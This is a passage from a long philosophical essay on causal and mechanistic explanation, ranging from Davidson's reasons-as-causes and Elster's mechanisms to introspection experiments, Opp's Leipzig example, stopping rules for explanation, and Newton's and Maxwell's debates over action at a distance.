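These philosophers also argued that a wish to raise one's arm can't cause the arm to be raised, because a cause has to be separate from its effect and the wish can't be described without mentioning the action. Davidson replied that the connection is between the descriptions, and the events can still be separate. For example, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but a dropped match may still have started the fire. He also thought we can know that a reason caused an action without knowing a law that connects the two. Someone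 who sees a rock hit a window knows why the window broke, without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows.

Justifying an action is still different from causing it. A fire downstairs justifies leaving the house, but it won't make a woman leave if she doesn't know about it. Davidson's claim is about her belief that there is a fire, which can cause her to leave.

Davidson's later paper *Freedom to Act* (1973) describes a case in which a wish and a belief cause exactly what a person wanted, yet the person does not act on them. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The wish and the belief so unnerve him that he loses his grip without choosing to let go.

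Another climber might start with the same wish and belief and let go on purpose. That would be a killing, whereas the first climber's case was an accident, even though both chains begin and end the same way. Philosophers call the first climber's route a deviant causal chain. It strengthens Elster's case for filling in the steps, because without them we can't say whether the climber acted or something happened to him.

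Davidson despaired of spelling out the right kind of route. Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1978 that when people act, they guide their movements as they make them. If a rescuer shouted from above, the climber who was letting go on purpose could tighten his grip again, while the unnerved climber might not be able to. This test works well for the climbers but is harder to apply to a movement that ends before anyone could correct it.

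If reasons are causes, they are presumably events in the brain, and a physical explanation might one day replace talk of wishes and beliefs. In 1983 Elster held that this couldn't yet be done. Olsson-Yaouzis uses the taxi drivers to illustrate an obstacle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor had described. One driver passes a man by keeping his foot steady on the pedal, and another by pressing it a little harder. The fear of robbery may also be a different brain state in each driver. A physical explanation that covered all of them would have to connect a very long list of brain states with a very long list of movements. Nobody can draw up such lists today, and even if somebody could, "they drove past because they feared robbery" would be a far simpler way to say what the cases have in common.

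### Does a rational action need further explanation?

Some social scientists think an explanation is finished once it reaches a good reason. The philosopher Martin Hollis wrote in 1977 that "rational action is its own explanation". In 1986 the sociologist James Coleman described rational action as action we need ask no more questions about. Another sociologist, Raymond Boudon, called a 1998 essay *Social Mechanisms without Black Boxes*. He argued that explaining what people do by their good reasons leaves no black box, whereas explaining it by their upbringing or culture does, because we then have to ask how these had their effect.

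This fits the way people ask questions. Hardly anyone asks for more explanation when a man carries an umbrella because the forecast mentioned rain, but if he carries it to protect himself from meteorites, people want to know what happened to make him do that.

But we can know that a step was reasonable without knowing how it happened. Two children may both answer that 6 + 3 is 9, one by counting up from six and the other from memory. A psychologist can find out which child is counting by timing them both on other sums, because counting takes longer when the number to be added is larger.

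Psychologists have also shown that preferences have causes that are not reasons. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 percent chose the certain option. Other students read the same choice in terms of deaths, with the certain option described as 400 people dying, and only 22 percent chose it. A good reason for choosing the certain option in one version is an equally good reason in the other. The wording affected what the students preferred, so an explanation that cited only their preferences would omit one of the causes of their choice.

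Boudon thought that people usually have good reasons for their beliefs too, even false ones. That may be true of a taxi driver in the last row of the table, who has the robbery figures as evidence. But the drivers who began the process had no such figures. Their suspicion of young black men is enough to explain why they drove past them, but we still need to explain where the suspicion came from, and its source may have little to do with good reasons.

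### The four pairs of stockings

Researchers often find out about people's reasons by asking them. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that the answers can be badly wrong. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked why they had chosen a pair, and almost everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested that position might have affected them. The researchers discovered the effect by accident while trying to influence people with the smell of the stockings.

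In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words. The pair "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pair doubled the frequency of the intended answer, from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

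People also mistook an effect for a cause. Some students watched an interview in which a teacher was warm, and others watched one in which the same man was cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked his looks, accent and mannerisms more, although these were essentially the same in both. They said these features had made them dislike him, but the experiment indicated that disliking him had made them dislike the features.

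Nisbett and Wilson admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), make a more interesting criticism, which goes back to Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller in 1978. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and follows the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer it". Because no pair is worse than the one before, she prefers each new pair in turn and ends up with the one on the far right. She compared quality at every step, so "I chose it for its quality" would correctly describe how she chose. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced him.

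This rule can't be the full explanation, because everyone who followed it would have chosen the last pair, and some people chose the first. But it makes the testable prediction that shoppers who look at the pairs from right to left will favor the pair on the far left.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends the shoppers on related grounds. It argues that sceptics confuse a mental process with its causes. A shopper may know that she compared the pairs and judged the last one best without knowing what led her to that judgment. This is a fair defense of her self-knowledge, but it is less helpful to someone who wants an unbroken chain, because whatever made her judge identical stockings differently is part of the chain, and she can't report it.

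People report what influenced their choices more accurately when they know which influences to consider. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. They calculated a correlation for each person, where 1 would mean that the two sets of weights rose and fell together exactly. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

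About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only slightly. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all those choices did, so they were probably not just inferring their reasons from their choices. They were less accurate about whether they had used particular shortcuts.

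Morris and colleagues asked about attributes shown on the screen, though, whereas position wasn't listed as an attribute of the stockings. Both results can be right, because people can often say which of the considerations in front of them counted most but may miss an influence they never thought of as a consideration. A stated reason is therefore useful evidence about a link, but a researcher still has to test it, for example by changing the order of the stockings.

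### Elster's second meaning of "mechanism"

Intentional chains are hard to predict even when people report their reasons accurately, because the same circumstances can give different people different reasons. This difficulty is the background to the narrower meaning Elster later gave to "mechanism". Persson (2012), in *Mechanistic explanation in social contexts*, quotes Elster's 2007 definition of mechanisms as common and easily recognised causal patterns "triggered under generally unknown conditions or with indeterminate consequences". We can use them to explain an event after it has happened, but not to predict it.

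Elster illustrates unknown conditions with the children of alcoholic parents. Some follow their parents' example, while others react against it and avoid alcohol. Both patterns are familiar, but nobody can predict which one a given child will show.

His example of indeterminate consequences is learning to swim. Training makes people better swimmers, which lowers their risk of drowning, but it also makes them more confident, which can raise the risk. Suppose lessons halve a man's risk for each hour in open water. If he then spends 50% more time in the water, his total risk falls by a quarter. If he spends three times as long there, it rises by half. Knowing only that both effects exist isn't enough to tell whether lessons will make him safer.

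One worry is that a pair of opposite patterns will fit whatever happens. If the child drinks, a researcher can say she was imitating her parents, and if she doesn't, that she was reacting against them. To explain either outcome, the researcher needs further evidence about that child, such as what she said about her parents' drinking before she was old enough to drink.

Persson has a different objection. Suppose researchers study one town and find that swimming lessons lead to more drownings, because men who learn in the indoor pool badly overestimate how far they can swim in the cold lake nearby. The consequences of lessons are no longer indeterminate there, so by Elster's definition there is no longer a mechanism. Elster expected a law to replace a mechanism once people knew what triggered it, but this finding isn't a law, because it may not hold in the next town. If only laws and mechanisms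 explain, then learning more about the drownings has left the researchers less able to explain them.

Persson thinks this can't be right, and that such local findings are common. He cites a 1982 study in which a model linking prices to the money supply worked for Sri Lanka but was "totally inadequate" for South Korea.

In *Social mechanisms and explanatory pluralism*, Fagan (2013) recounts how Kimberly Chuang defended Elster by arguing that the mechanism is the general pattern, which still exists after somebody has worked out one instance of it. Persson answered that the general pattern does not help people who already know what happened in their own case. Fagan thinks both sides can agree if they accept that an explanation can be improved either by making it cover more cases or by describing one case in more detail.

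That seems the best solution. What Elster now calls a causal chain is already a detailed account of how one event came about, so he would only have to drop the claim that explaining an event always means showing that it fits a general pattern. Someone who found out how long honest passengers in one city will wait for a taxi could then explain how far the drivers' suspicions had been self-fulfilling there, even if passengers in other cities were more patient.

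## How far down an explanation must go

Loury's explanation of the taxi robberies ends with what drivers and passengers believe and want. It leaves out how a brain forms a belief, how neurons carry signals, and how molecules move in those neurons. Most sociologists would be happy to stop at the beliefs, but anyone who thinks that explaining means opening black boxes needs a reason for leaving these closed.

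### Suppes's observation

In 1970 the American philosopher Patrick Suppes observed that one generation's mechanism is a black box for the next, which tries to explain it by something more basic. The explanation of how aspirin works changed in this way in the years after Vane's experiment.

Elster quoted Suppes in 1983 and argued that this happens because a description counts as a mechanism only by contrast with a coarser one. "Aspirin inhibits an enzyme" gives the mechanism behind "aspirin relieves pain", but it is the coarser description when compared with "aspirin attaches an acetyl group to serine 530".

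Local causality is a property of the world rather than of descriptions of it. If causes act only on what is next to them in space and time, they do so however people describe them. Elster can therefore hold that causal chains in the world have no gaps, and also that every description has a grain, which is how finely it divides a system in size and time.

One might hope to avoid choosing a grain by shrinking the time between cause and effect to nothing. Economists often write simultaneous equations, in which two quantities determine each other with no delay. Elster remarked that such equations only seem to reach this limit, and a made-up potato market shows why. Let p be the price of a sack in dollars and q the crop in thousands of sacks:

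p = 12 − q
q = p/2

The only solution is a price of 8 dollars and a crop of 4,000 sacks. Although the two seem to determine each other at once, farmers plant before they know what the crop will sell for. If they go by last year's price, and that was 12 dollars, they grow 6,000 sacks, which sell at 6 dollars. The next year they grow 3,000, which sell at 9 dollars, and the year after that 4,500, which sell at 7.50. The price swings around 8 dollars and gets closer to it each year. The equations give the price and crop that this process approaches, but not the steps along the way.

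The equations don't even show that the price will settle. If the farmers respond more strongly to price, with q = 2p, the solution is a price of 4 dollars. But after a year at 5 dollars, the farmers grow 10,000 sacks, which sell at 2 dollars. The next year they grow 4,000, which sell at 8 dollars, and the year after that they grow 16,000, more than they can sell at any price.

### Opp's paradox

The German sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp argued in *Explanations by mechanisms in the social sciences* (2005) that a rule against all black boxes is self-defeating. His example is the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig in October 1989, which contributed to the collapse of East Germany. A short explanation of the demonstrations is that the Soviet Union, Poland and Hungary had been liberalising.

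Opp fills in the steps. Liberalisation abroad made East Germans more discontented and more confident that their own protests could achieve something. They discussed this with people they knew and encouraged one another to act. The Nikolai Church, close to Karl Marx Square, had held Monday prayers since 1982, and people who wanted to leave the country were already voicing their discontent there. Others joined them. The last step needs no mechanism, because a crowd that gathers in a square to show its discontent is a demonstration by definition.

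He then adds another step. Discontented people who feel influential may come to think that they have a duty to be politically active and to encourage others. The explanation grows like this:

| Steps in between | Chain | Links with no mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Liberalisation → demonstrations | 1 |
| 1 | Liberalisation → discontent and influence → demonstrations | 2 |
| 2 | Liberalisation → discontent and influence → encouragement → demonstrations | 3 |
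| 3 | Liberalisation → discontent and influence → duty → encouragement → demonstrations | 4 |

An explanation with k intermediate steps has k + 1 links that still lack a mechanism. If each such link counts against an explanation, the bare claim in the top row is the best of the four, and discovering another step always makes an explanation worse. Under this rule, no explanation could ever be finished either. Opp compares the rule to the Münchhausen trilemma, in which people who demand a justification for every statement must go on forever, argue in a circle or stop at an arbitrary point.

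One reply is that Opp should measure the gaps instead of counting them. Suppose twenty weeks passed between some event abroad and the first large demonstration. Adding three intermediate steps might split this time into gaps of eight, six, four and two weeks. There are now four gaps instead of one, but the total is unchanged and the longest is only eight weeks. That is progress by Elster's standard, but not necessarily by that of Machamer and colleagues, for whom a gap is an activity nobody can name, however short the time. Measuring the gaps also doesn't settle when to stop, since any gap can be halved again.

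A better reply is to consider which questions the new steps answer. The fuller account explains why people protested on Mondays and why they met near this church, which the top row of the table can't. It also suggests what might have prevented the protests, since Opp thinks they might never have begun without the prayers. The step about duty helps to explain why people took the risk of encouraging others when they could have stayed at home and let someone else protest. It also raises the question of where the sense of duty came from, which nobody could have asked about the top row. Each new link can also be tested. Opp and his colleagues surveyed people in Leipzig in 1990 about their discontent, their sense of influence and their friends' encouragement the year before.

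This reply removes the paradox, because having more unanswered questions than before is no loss if the old ones now have answers. It doesn't end the regress, though, since someone can always ask another question.

Opp himself proposes dropping the rule. He takes what he calls the liberal position, that discovering a relation between two variables is progress and discovering its mechanism later is further progress. He points out that researchers have to establish a relation before they can explain it. For example, they have to find out whether corporatism, in which unions and employers negotiate policy with the government, lowers unemployment. A simple relation may also become a step in a causal chain that nobody has thought of yet. Someone might find that people who identify less with their region do less political work for it, and a later researcher might use this to explain how European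 unification weakens regional politics.

This is sound advice about research, but it leaves open when a relation is enough to explain something. The link between barometer readings and storms was also a discovery, yet the readings don't explain the storms. Opp himself describes correlations as only a first step.

### Stopping at physics, or wherever a field stops

A stopping point consists of the parts and activities that a field accepts without further explanation. The most demanding proposal allows only one stopping point, fundamental physics. Olsson-Yaouzis attributes it to the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who wrote in 1984 that an adequate explanation has to describe the fundamental causal process. For example, to explain why a searchlight beam sweeps across the sky, we have to look at how the lamp moves and produces light. The beam's earlier positions don't cause its later ones, since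 blocking the light for a second doesn't change where the beam points afterwards.

That is a good reason to look for real causes, but requiring explanations to reach down to physics takes a further argument. By Salmon's standard, the gas law explains something only because molecules explain the gas law, and most of what biologists and sociologists call explanations would not qualify. Vane's explanation would not qualify either, since he said nothing about the particles that make up an enzyme. By the same standard, nobody has fully explained anything if physicists have not yet reached the lowest level.

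Stuart Glennan's 1996 account of mechanisms also ends in physics. As Machamer and colleagues describe it, a lower-level mechanism underlies every causal law except the fundamental ones. This is easier to accept, because a biologist can agree that the chain of mechanisms ends at fundamental laws and still explain only the part she studies.

People disagree partly because they have different views of what an explanation is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Salmon thought that explanations are things or structures in the world, whereas others think they are representations of it. If an explanation is the causal structure itself, omitting any detail leaves out part of the explanation, but if it is a description, people can choose among many true ones. Olsson-Yaouzis takes the second view and uses the Titanic as an example. "The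 sinking of the Titanic" and "the sinking of the largest ship afloat" describe the same event, and an iceberg caused it under either description. So even if all causes are physical, an explanation doesn't have to use the vocabulary of physics.

Most mechanists want to stop much earlier. They explain what a system does by its immediate parts and treat how those parts behave as a separate question. L. R. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, asks why they stop after one step. Mechanists reject black-box accounts because describing a system's parts explains more. By the same reasoning, describing the parts of those parts should explain more still, and so on down to physics. Someone who accepts this argument can say that biologists stop early only because nobody could take in the full account.

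Machamer and colleagues answer by describing what scientists do. In their view, an account "bottoms out" in whatever a researcher or field takes to be unproblematic, and what a field accepts changes over time. In 2000, molecular biologists typically stopped at large molecules, smaller molecules and ions, and at four kinds of activity: mechanical (such as turning and fitting together), electrochemical (such as bonding), energetic (such as diffusion across a membrane) and electromagnetic (such as the conduction of nerve impulses). They rarely went down to quantum physics to explain a chemical bond, though Machamer and colleagues allow that some problem might require it. Neurobiologists who study how whole animals behave may stop well above molecules.

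This account is accurate, but Franklin-Hall objects that it only reports what scientists do. She compares it to defining a species as any group of organisms that taxonomists recognise as a species. A field can also stop explaining too early. Before the CAST trial, for example, many heart specialists took it as unproblematic that removing extra heartbeats would prevent deaths, but this assumption proved wrong.

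### Why stop at individuals?

Analytical sociology, a movement that has defended explanation by mechanisms since the 1990s, stops its explanations at individuals. Peter Hedström, one of its leading figures, holds that the parts of a social mechanism are people and its activities are what they do. This is close to the view that a rational action needs no further explanation, but Hedström's reasons are different. Olsson-Yaouzis examines whether those reasons justify stopping at individuals in particular.

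A sociologist can stop at individuals, without explaining their brains, because many different brain states can amount to the same belief. Hedström relies more on relevance, and he and Petri Ylikoski wrote in 2010 that the question someone asks determines which details of a mechanism belong in the answer. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had developed a version of this idea in 1980, arguing that every why-question contains a contrast, even if unstated. Someone who asks "Why did the taxi driver drive on?" may want to know why he drove on rather than stopping for an ice cream, or why he, rather than the bus driver, drove on, and the answers are different.

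How much detail an explanation needs also depends on who is asking. If a child asks why a match caught fire, "because I struck it" is enough. An engineer may want to know that friction turned a little red phosphorus into white phosphorus, which burns in air, and that the heat released oxygen from a chemical in the match head. Both answers are true. Similarly, a sociologist who asks why taxis drive past young black men doesn't need an explanation of what happens in the drivers' neurons.

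Olsson-Yaouzis replies that these reasons apply equally one level up. People can organise a firm in countless ways, and almost anything can serve as money, so many different arrangements of individuals can amount to the same social fact. Some sociological questions may also be about the effects of xenophobia in a society, regardless of which individuals hold which beliefs. If Hedström can ignore neurons because of multiple forms and relevance, other sociologists can ignore individuals for the same reasons.

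Hedström also argues for going down to individuals because it helps to avoid mistaking a correlation for a cause. Children who grow up with many bookshelves may be more likely to go to college, but perhaps only because educated parents both buy bookshelves and send their children to college. Someone who looked at what the children wanted and believed might find that the shelves had no effect on them.

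That may well work for the bookshelves. But Olsson-Yaouzis points out that facts about individuals can mislead in the same way. Antisocial attitudes may correlate with crime because some gene contributes to both, and a researcher would have to look at biology to find out. Removing all risk of this mistake would mean going all the way down to physics. If some risk is acceptable, sociologists have to weigh it against the relevance they would lose by going further down, and the balance may not always favor explanations about individuals. Researchers can also reduce the risk without going further down. For example, they could give bookshelves to randomly chosen families and compare how many children from those families and from others go to college, without asking any child what she believes.

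Olsson-Yaouzis still thinks the demand that explanations refer to individuals is partly right, because an explanation shouldn't be completely cut off from the rest of science. Adam Smith's invisible hand, which is supposed to turn self-interest into public benefit, is acceptable because Smith gave some idea of how buyers and sellers bring the result about. Hegel's world spirit, which is supposed to guide history, comes with no such account. But a rough idea is often enough. We accept that Bengt's French improved because he spent the summer in France. Nobody can describe what happened in his brain, but a brain could plausibly learn French that way.

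### Whether more detail is better

Another rule is to include whatever makes a difference to the phenomenon, regardless of its level. In the gas example, the average speed of the molecules makes a difference to the pressure, but swapping the positions of two identical molecules does not. So an explanation of the pressure has to mention molecules but can leave out where each one is.

Critics had accused mechanists of believing that more detail always improves an explanation. Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that some details are necessary, but more are not always better. They also treat the phenomenon being explained as a contrast, which makes the rule easier to apply. A detail is relevant if it helps explain why one outcome occurred rather than another.

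How aspirin disables the enzyme hardly matters when explaining why a patient's fever went down rather than staying up, because any drug that reduced prostaglandin in the same way would have had much the same effect. But the chemistry is essential to explaining why a single aspirin affects blood clotting for days, while the effect of ibuprofen wears off within about a day. Aspirin's acetyl group stays attached to the enzyme, and platelets can't make new enzyme, whereas ibuprofen comes off again.

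Leaving details out can also help for a purely logical reason. "If A, then C" implies "if A and B, then C", whatever B is, but the second statement doesn't imply the first. "If a balloon's absolute temperature rises by a tenth at constant pressure, its volume grows by a tenth" applies to helium and air alike. Adding "and the balloon contains helium" limits the statement to helium, so the shorter version is more informative.

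An earlier defense of omitting details was weaker than the 2020 claim, which implies that some details would not belong even in an ideal explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that Craver denies ever having held that more detail is better. He points out that in 2006 he acknowledged that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit details. Someone who wants every explanation to end in physics can accept both points, because they leave the complete account as the ideal.

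Difference-making works well for deciding which details to leave out at the same level, but less well for deciding how far down to go. The enzyme makes a difference to the fever, serine 530 makes a difference to the enzyme, and the forces between atoms make a difference to serine 530, so changing any of these enough would change the patient's temperature. A mechanist can reply that once we know how much prostaglandin there is, the atoms make no further difference to the fever. That reply works for this question, but the mechanist has to assume that the prostaglandin level is a suitable place to stop, and someone else could use the same reasoning to stop at "the patient took an effective drug".

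### Quarter-neurons

Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have no principled rule for choosing either the parts or the level. Her example is a neuron that releases a chemical messenger at one end when a different messenger reaches the other end. Textbooks explain this by describing channels in the cell's membrane that open one after another and let in charged particles. She invents three bad explanations that still describe organised parts and connect the input to the output.

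In the first explanation, the messenger makes the membrane vibrate slightly, and the release follows the vibration. She supposes that the vibration always happens but has no effect on what follows. This would count as a mechanism under Opp's definition, which requires only that an intermediate step correlate with the others. Most mechanists would exclude it because they require real causes, and an intervention that stopped the vibration would show that the release still occurs without it.

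The second bad explanation cuts the neuron into four equal lengths. The messenger changes the state of the first quarter, the first quarter changes the second, and so on until the last quarter releases its own messenger. Each step is causal and every statement is true, but no biologist would be satisfied. The third describes the whole process atom by atom.

Franklin-Hall applies Craver's tests for real parts to quarter-neurons. Scientists should be able to detect a part with several kinds of instrument, but they can detect a quarter-neuron's properties that way too. An electron microscope shows how dense the material is in each place, and the scientist decides where one part ends and another begins. Scientists should also be able to use a part to change something else, and the part should exist in healthy cells. Quarter-neurons pass both of these tests. They also pass the mutual manipulability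 test, since disabling a quarter changes what the neuron does and stimulating the neuron changes what the quarter does.

The most promising test requires a part to have stable properties. If a little stability is enough, the neuron's quarters qualify. If only the most stable parts qualify, the test favors the particles of physics over proteins, which lose their shape in surroundings that are too acidic or alkaline. Franklin-Hall tries a compromise that requires a part to keep its relevant properties in all conditions where the whole system keeps working. The quarters also pass this test, because each must pass on the signal whenever the neuron does.

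The rule of going only one level down then fails too, because "one level down" means the mechanism's immediate parts. To apply the rule, we must first know what counts as a part.

Her tests show that the usual criteria are too weak, but we can still object to the quarters because they help answer very few questions. Someone could check a damaged neuron quarter by quarter to find where it has stopped conducting. But the quarters don't explain what would happen without sodium in the surrounding fluid, or why a local anaesthetic stops the signal. The channels explain both, because sodium normally enters through them and the anaesthetic blocks them. This is a reason to prefer channels to quarters that doesn't depend on what biologists approve of.

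It doesn't determine where an explanation should stop, however, because the atom-by-atom account could in principle answer those questions and others. No one seems to have found a stopping rule that works without reference to a question. Once someone has specified the contrast, though, whether a given detail affects it is a matter of fact, so the stopping point isn't arbitrary. Two scientists with different questions can both be right to stop at different levels of detail.

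A scientist who has chosen her question and level of detail still has to check whether she has missed anything. In *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, Baetu (2015) proposes doing this with simulations. The scientist builds a mathematical model of the parts she knows about, using values that fit the real system, and checks whether it reproduces the phenomenon. If a model of aspirin's known effects predicts that a fever will fall by 0.6°C and it actually falls by 1°C, something may be missing. A match is good evidence that the listed parts are enough to produce the result, but it can't show that they are the best way to divide the system. For example, a model made of four quarter-neurons, each with the right delay, would reproduce the timing of the signal perfectly.

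## How physics changed what counts as a mechanism

Two people can agree on the question and on how much detail the answer needs, but disagree about which kinds of step the answer may contain. Scientists change what they accept as a step in two ways. They may explain an accepted step by finer ones, as chemists did with "aspirin inhibits an enzyme" and as Suppes expected each generation to do. Or they may accept a kind of step that their predecessors would have rejected, as physicists did with gravity and again with electromagnetism.

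### Contact and vortices

In the seventeenth century, René Descartes, Robert Boyle and others held that physical change comes from pieces of matter moving and pushing on one another. This view, called the mechanical philosophy, was a reaction against explanations by hidden "qualities", which often just renamed what they were supposed to explain. It came with a test of understanding, which the linguist Noam Chomsky describes in an essay on chomsky.info. Galileo thought we understand a theory only if we could duplicate what it describes "by means of appropriate artificial devices".

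Descartes proposed a contact mechanism for almost everything. He thought that magnets attract iron because tiny screw-shaped particles stream through matching threaded pores in both, and that the planets go round the sun because a vortex, a huge whirlpool of fine fluid, carries them along.

A vortex is easy to picture, but Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Lecture Notes* on Newton point out that Descartes had no equation for how one moves. His theory could explain why planets circle the sun, but not predict how long any orbit takes.

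### Newton's law and its critics

Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687) had the opposite strengths. In modern notation, his law says that any two pieces of matter attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The r² comes from the planets. A planet that moves in a circle of radius r and takes a time T to go round accelerates toward the sun at 4π²r/T². The astronomer Johannes Kepler had found that T² is proportional to r³. If T² = kr³, the acceleration is 4π²/(kr²), so a planet twice as far away accelerates a quarter as much.

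The same rule applies to the moon and to falling stones. A stone near the ground falls 4.9 metres in its first second. The moon is 60 times as far from the earth's center, so it should fall 4.9/3,600 metres, or 1.4 millimetres, below a straight path each second, which matches its observed motion.

Newton's law of gravitation doesn't describe what happens between the two bodies. Descartes Agonistes' *How Facts & Problems Evolve when Natural Philosophies Change* (2020) explains how strange this was. Under the law, the atoms at the center of a distant star are pulling on every atom in your body right now, and the space in between plays no part.

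Christiaan Huygens, the leading scientist on the Continent, accepted that gravity toward the sun holds the planets in their orbits and weakens with the square of the distance. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* quotes him rejecting the idea that all the small parts of bodies attract one another, because no principle of mechanics could explain such attraction. He preferred to think that an unseen medium pushes bodies together. Gottfried Leibniz published a vortex theory in 1689 that produced elliptical orbits and agreed with the inverse-square rule. So for a single planet, the same mathematics fitted both a pull across empty space and a push from a fluid.

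Leibniz's later objections were harsher. In a letter published in 1712, he called gravity without a mechanism an "occult quality" and a perpetual miracle. In a reply he drafted but never sent, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophy*, Newton answered that hardness has no mechanical explanation either. Explanations by contact assume that bodies are hard and take up space, he argued, yet nobody calls those qualities miracles. The mechanical philosophers also left some qualities unexplained, and Newton wanted to know why gravity couldn't be one of them.

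Leibniz could say that hardness and size are intelligible in themselves but attraction isn't. But Newton had a better answer to the charge that "attraction" was an empty word. Saying that planets have a power to circle the sun would only restate what astronomers see, whereas Newton's law gives the strength of the pull and applies to stones and moons as well as planets.

### What Newton himself believed

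In January 1693, Newton told the theologian Richard Bentley that he did not claim to know the cause of gravity, in a letter quoted by Merz (1906). The following month, in the *Original letter from Isaac Newton to Richard Bentley*, he called it "so great an absurdity" that one body might act on another through a vacuum with nothing to convey the force. He wrote that gravity must have an agent, but that he had left his readers to consider whether it was material or immaterial.

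Historians still argue about this letter because the *Principia* appears to allow action at a distance. Some think Newton was rejecting only the idea that gravity is essential to matter, which he and Bentley associated with atheism. On that reading, God could have given bodies the power to attract at a distance. The letter can be read this way, but Newton's objection to attraction without an intermediary is hard to reconcile with it.

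Newton was more guarded in public. His *General Scholium*, which he added to the *Principia* in 1713, gives a reason why contact could hardly cause gravity. Mechanical causes act on the surface of a body, but gravity acts in proportion to the quantity of matter inside it. A wind pushes a hollow ball as hard as a solid one of the same size, whereas the earth pulls the solid one harder. Newton wrote that he had not been able to find the cause of gravity from the phenomena, and added, "I frame no hypotheses". It was enough for him that gravity exists, follows the laws he had stated and accounts for the motions of the planets and the sea.

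Newton's law of gravity depended partly on what the missing mechanism was. Newton assumed that if the sun pulls Jupiter, Jupiter pulls the sun equally hard in return. That follows from his laws of motion if the two act directly on each other. But if a fluid pushes Jupiter inward, the fluid could recoil instead, and the sun need not move at all. Newton's editor Roger Cotes pointed this out to him before the second edition. The assumption therefore had to be justified by its predictions.

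### What the law predicted and vortices could not

The General Scholium also argues that the same vortex can't explain both how a single planet moves and how long different planets take to go round the sun. A planet's distance from the sun varies a little, and the line from the planet to the sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A fluid that carries the planet in this way must move a quarter as fast at four times the distance. The circle there is four times as long, so the fluid takes 16 times as long to go round. But under Kepler's rule comparing different planets, a planet four times as far out takes only 8 times as long.

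A defender of Descartes's vortices could give each planet its own band of fluid with its own rule. Comets were much harder to accommodate, and they persuaded Huygens to give up the vortices. They cross the planets' paths at steep angles, and some orbit the sun in the opposite direction. A fluid thick enough to carry the planets should have slowed or deflected the comets.

One of these backward comets became a famous test. Edmond Halley noticed that the comet of 1682 had followed nearly the same path as the comet of 1607, which suggested that they were the same comet, returning about every 75 years. The French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut and two colleagues calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay it. They predicted that it would pass closest to the sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month, and it reached that point on 13 March.

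The law also seemed to have a serious flaw. The point where the moon is farthest from the earth moves round the earth in about nine years, and Newton's theory seemed to explain only half of this movement. Clairaut first proposed adding a small term to the law that falls off as 1/r⁴. He then carried the calculation further and found that the inverse-square law alone gave the full movement.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton*, Newton's ideas were firmly established in Britain by about 1710. Opinion on the Continent shifted in their favor between the late 1730s and the 1750s, as results like Clairaut's accumulated. Astronomers there had found that they could treat each small deviation from a predicted orbit as a sign of some further force, look for that force, and usually find it, even though they still didn't know how gravity crosses space.

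By then attraction was an ordinary step in other explanations. The moon raises tides, for example, because it pulls on the near side of the earth more strongly than on the far side. Newton considered only the part of the pull that lifts the water. In the 1770s Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that the sideways part, which drags water across the surface, matters far more. He corrected the mechanism of the tides without explaining attraction itself.

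### Fields without an ether

Electric charges and magnets also seem to act across empty space, and by 1800 physicists had inverse-square laws for both. The British physicist James Clerk Maxwell wanted to know what happened in the space between them. In *On Physical Lines of Force* (1861–62), he imagined space full of tiny spinning cells whose axes point along the magnetic force. Neighboring cells that spin the same way would rub against each other, so he placed small round particles between them, like the idle wheels in a gear train. In this model, an electric current is a flow of these particles.

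Maxwell then made the cells elastic and calculated how fast a sideways vibration would travel through them. Using other people's electrical measurements, he got 310,740 kilometres per second, close to the measured speed of light he had, which was 314,858. He concluded that light is a wave in the same medium that produces electricity and magnetism.

Maxwell called the idle wheels awkward and never claimed that they were real. In 1865 he published the theory again without them, keeping the equations and a medium that stores energy. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought the theory was still incomplete. In lectures at Baltimore in 1884, he said that he could understand a thing only if he could make a mechanical model of it, and that this was why he couldn't grasp the electromagnetic theory.

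But the French mathematician Henri Poincaré showed around 1890 that if the equations have one mechanical explanation, they have infinitely many. The same difficulty arose with Ashby's wheel and electrical circuit, which obeyed the same equation. A physicist could therefore meet Kelvin's demand without learning what space contains.

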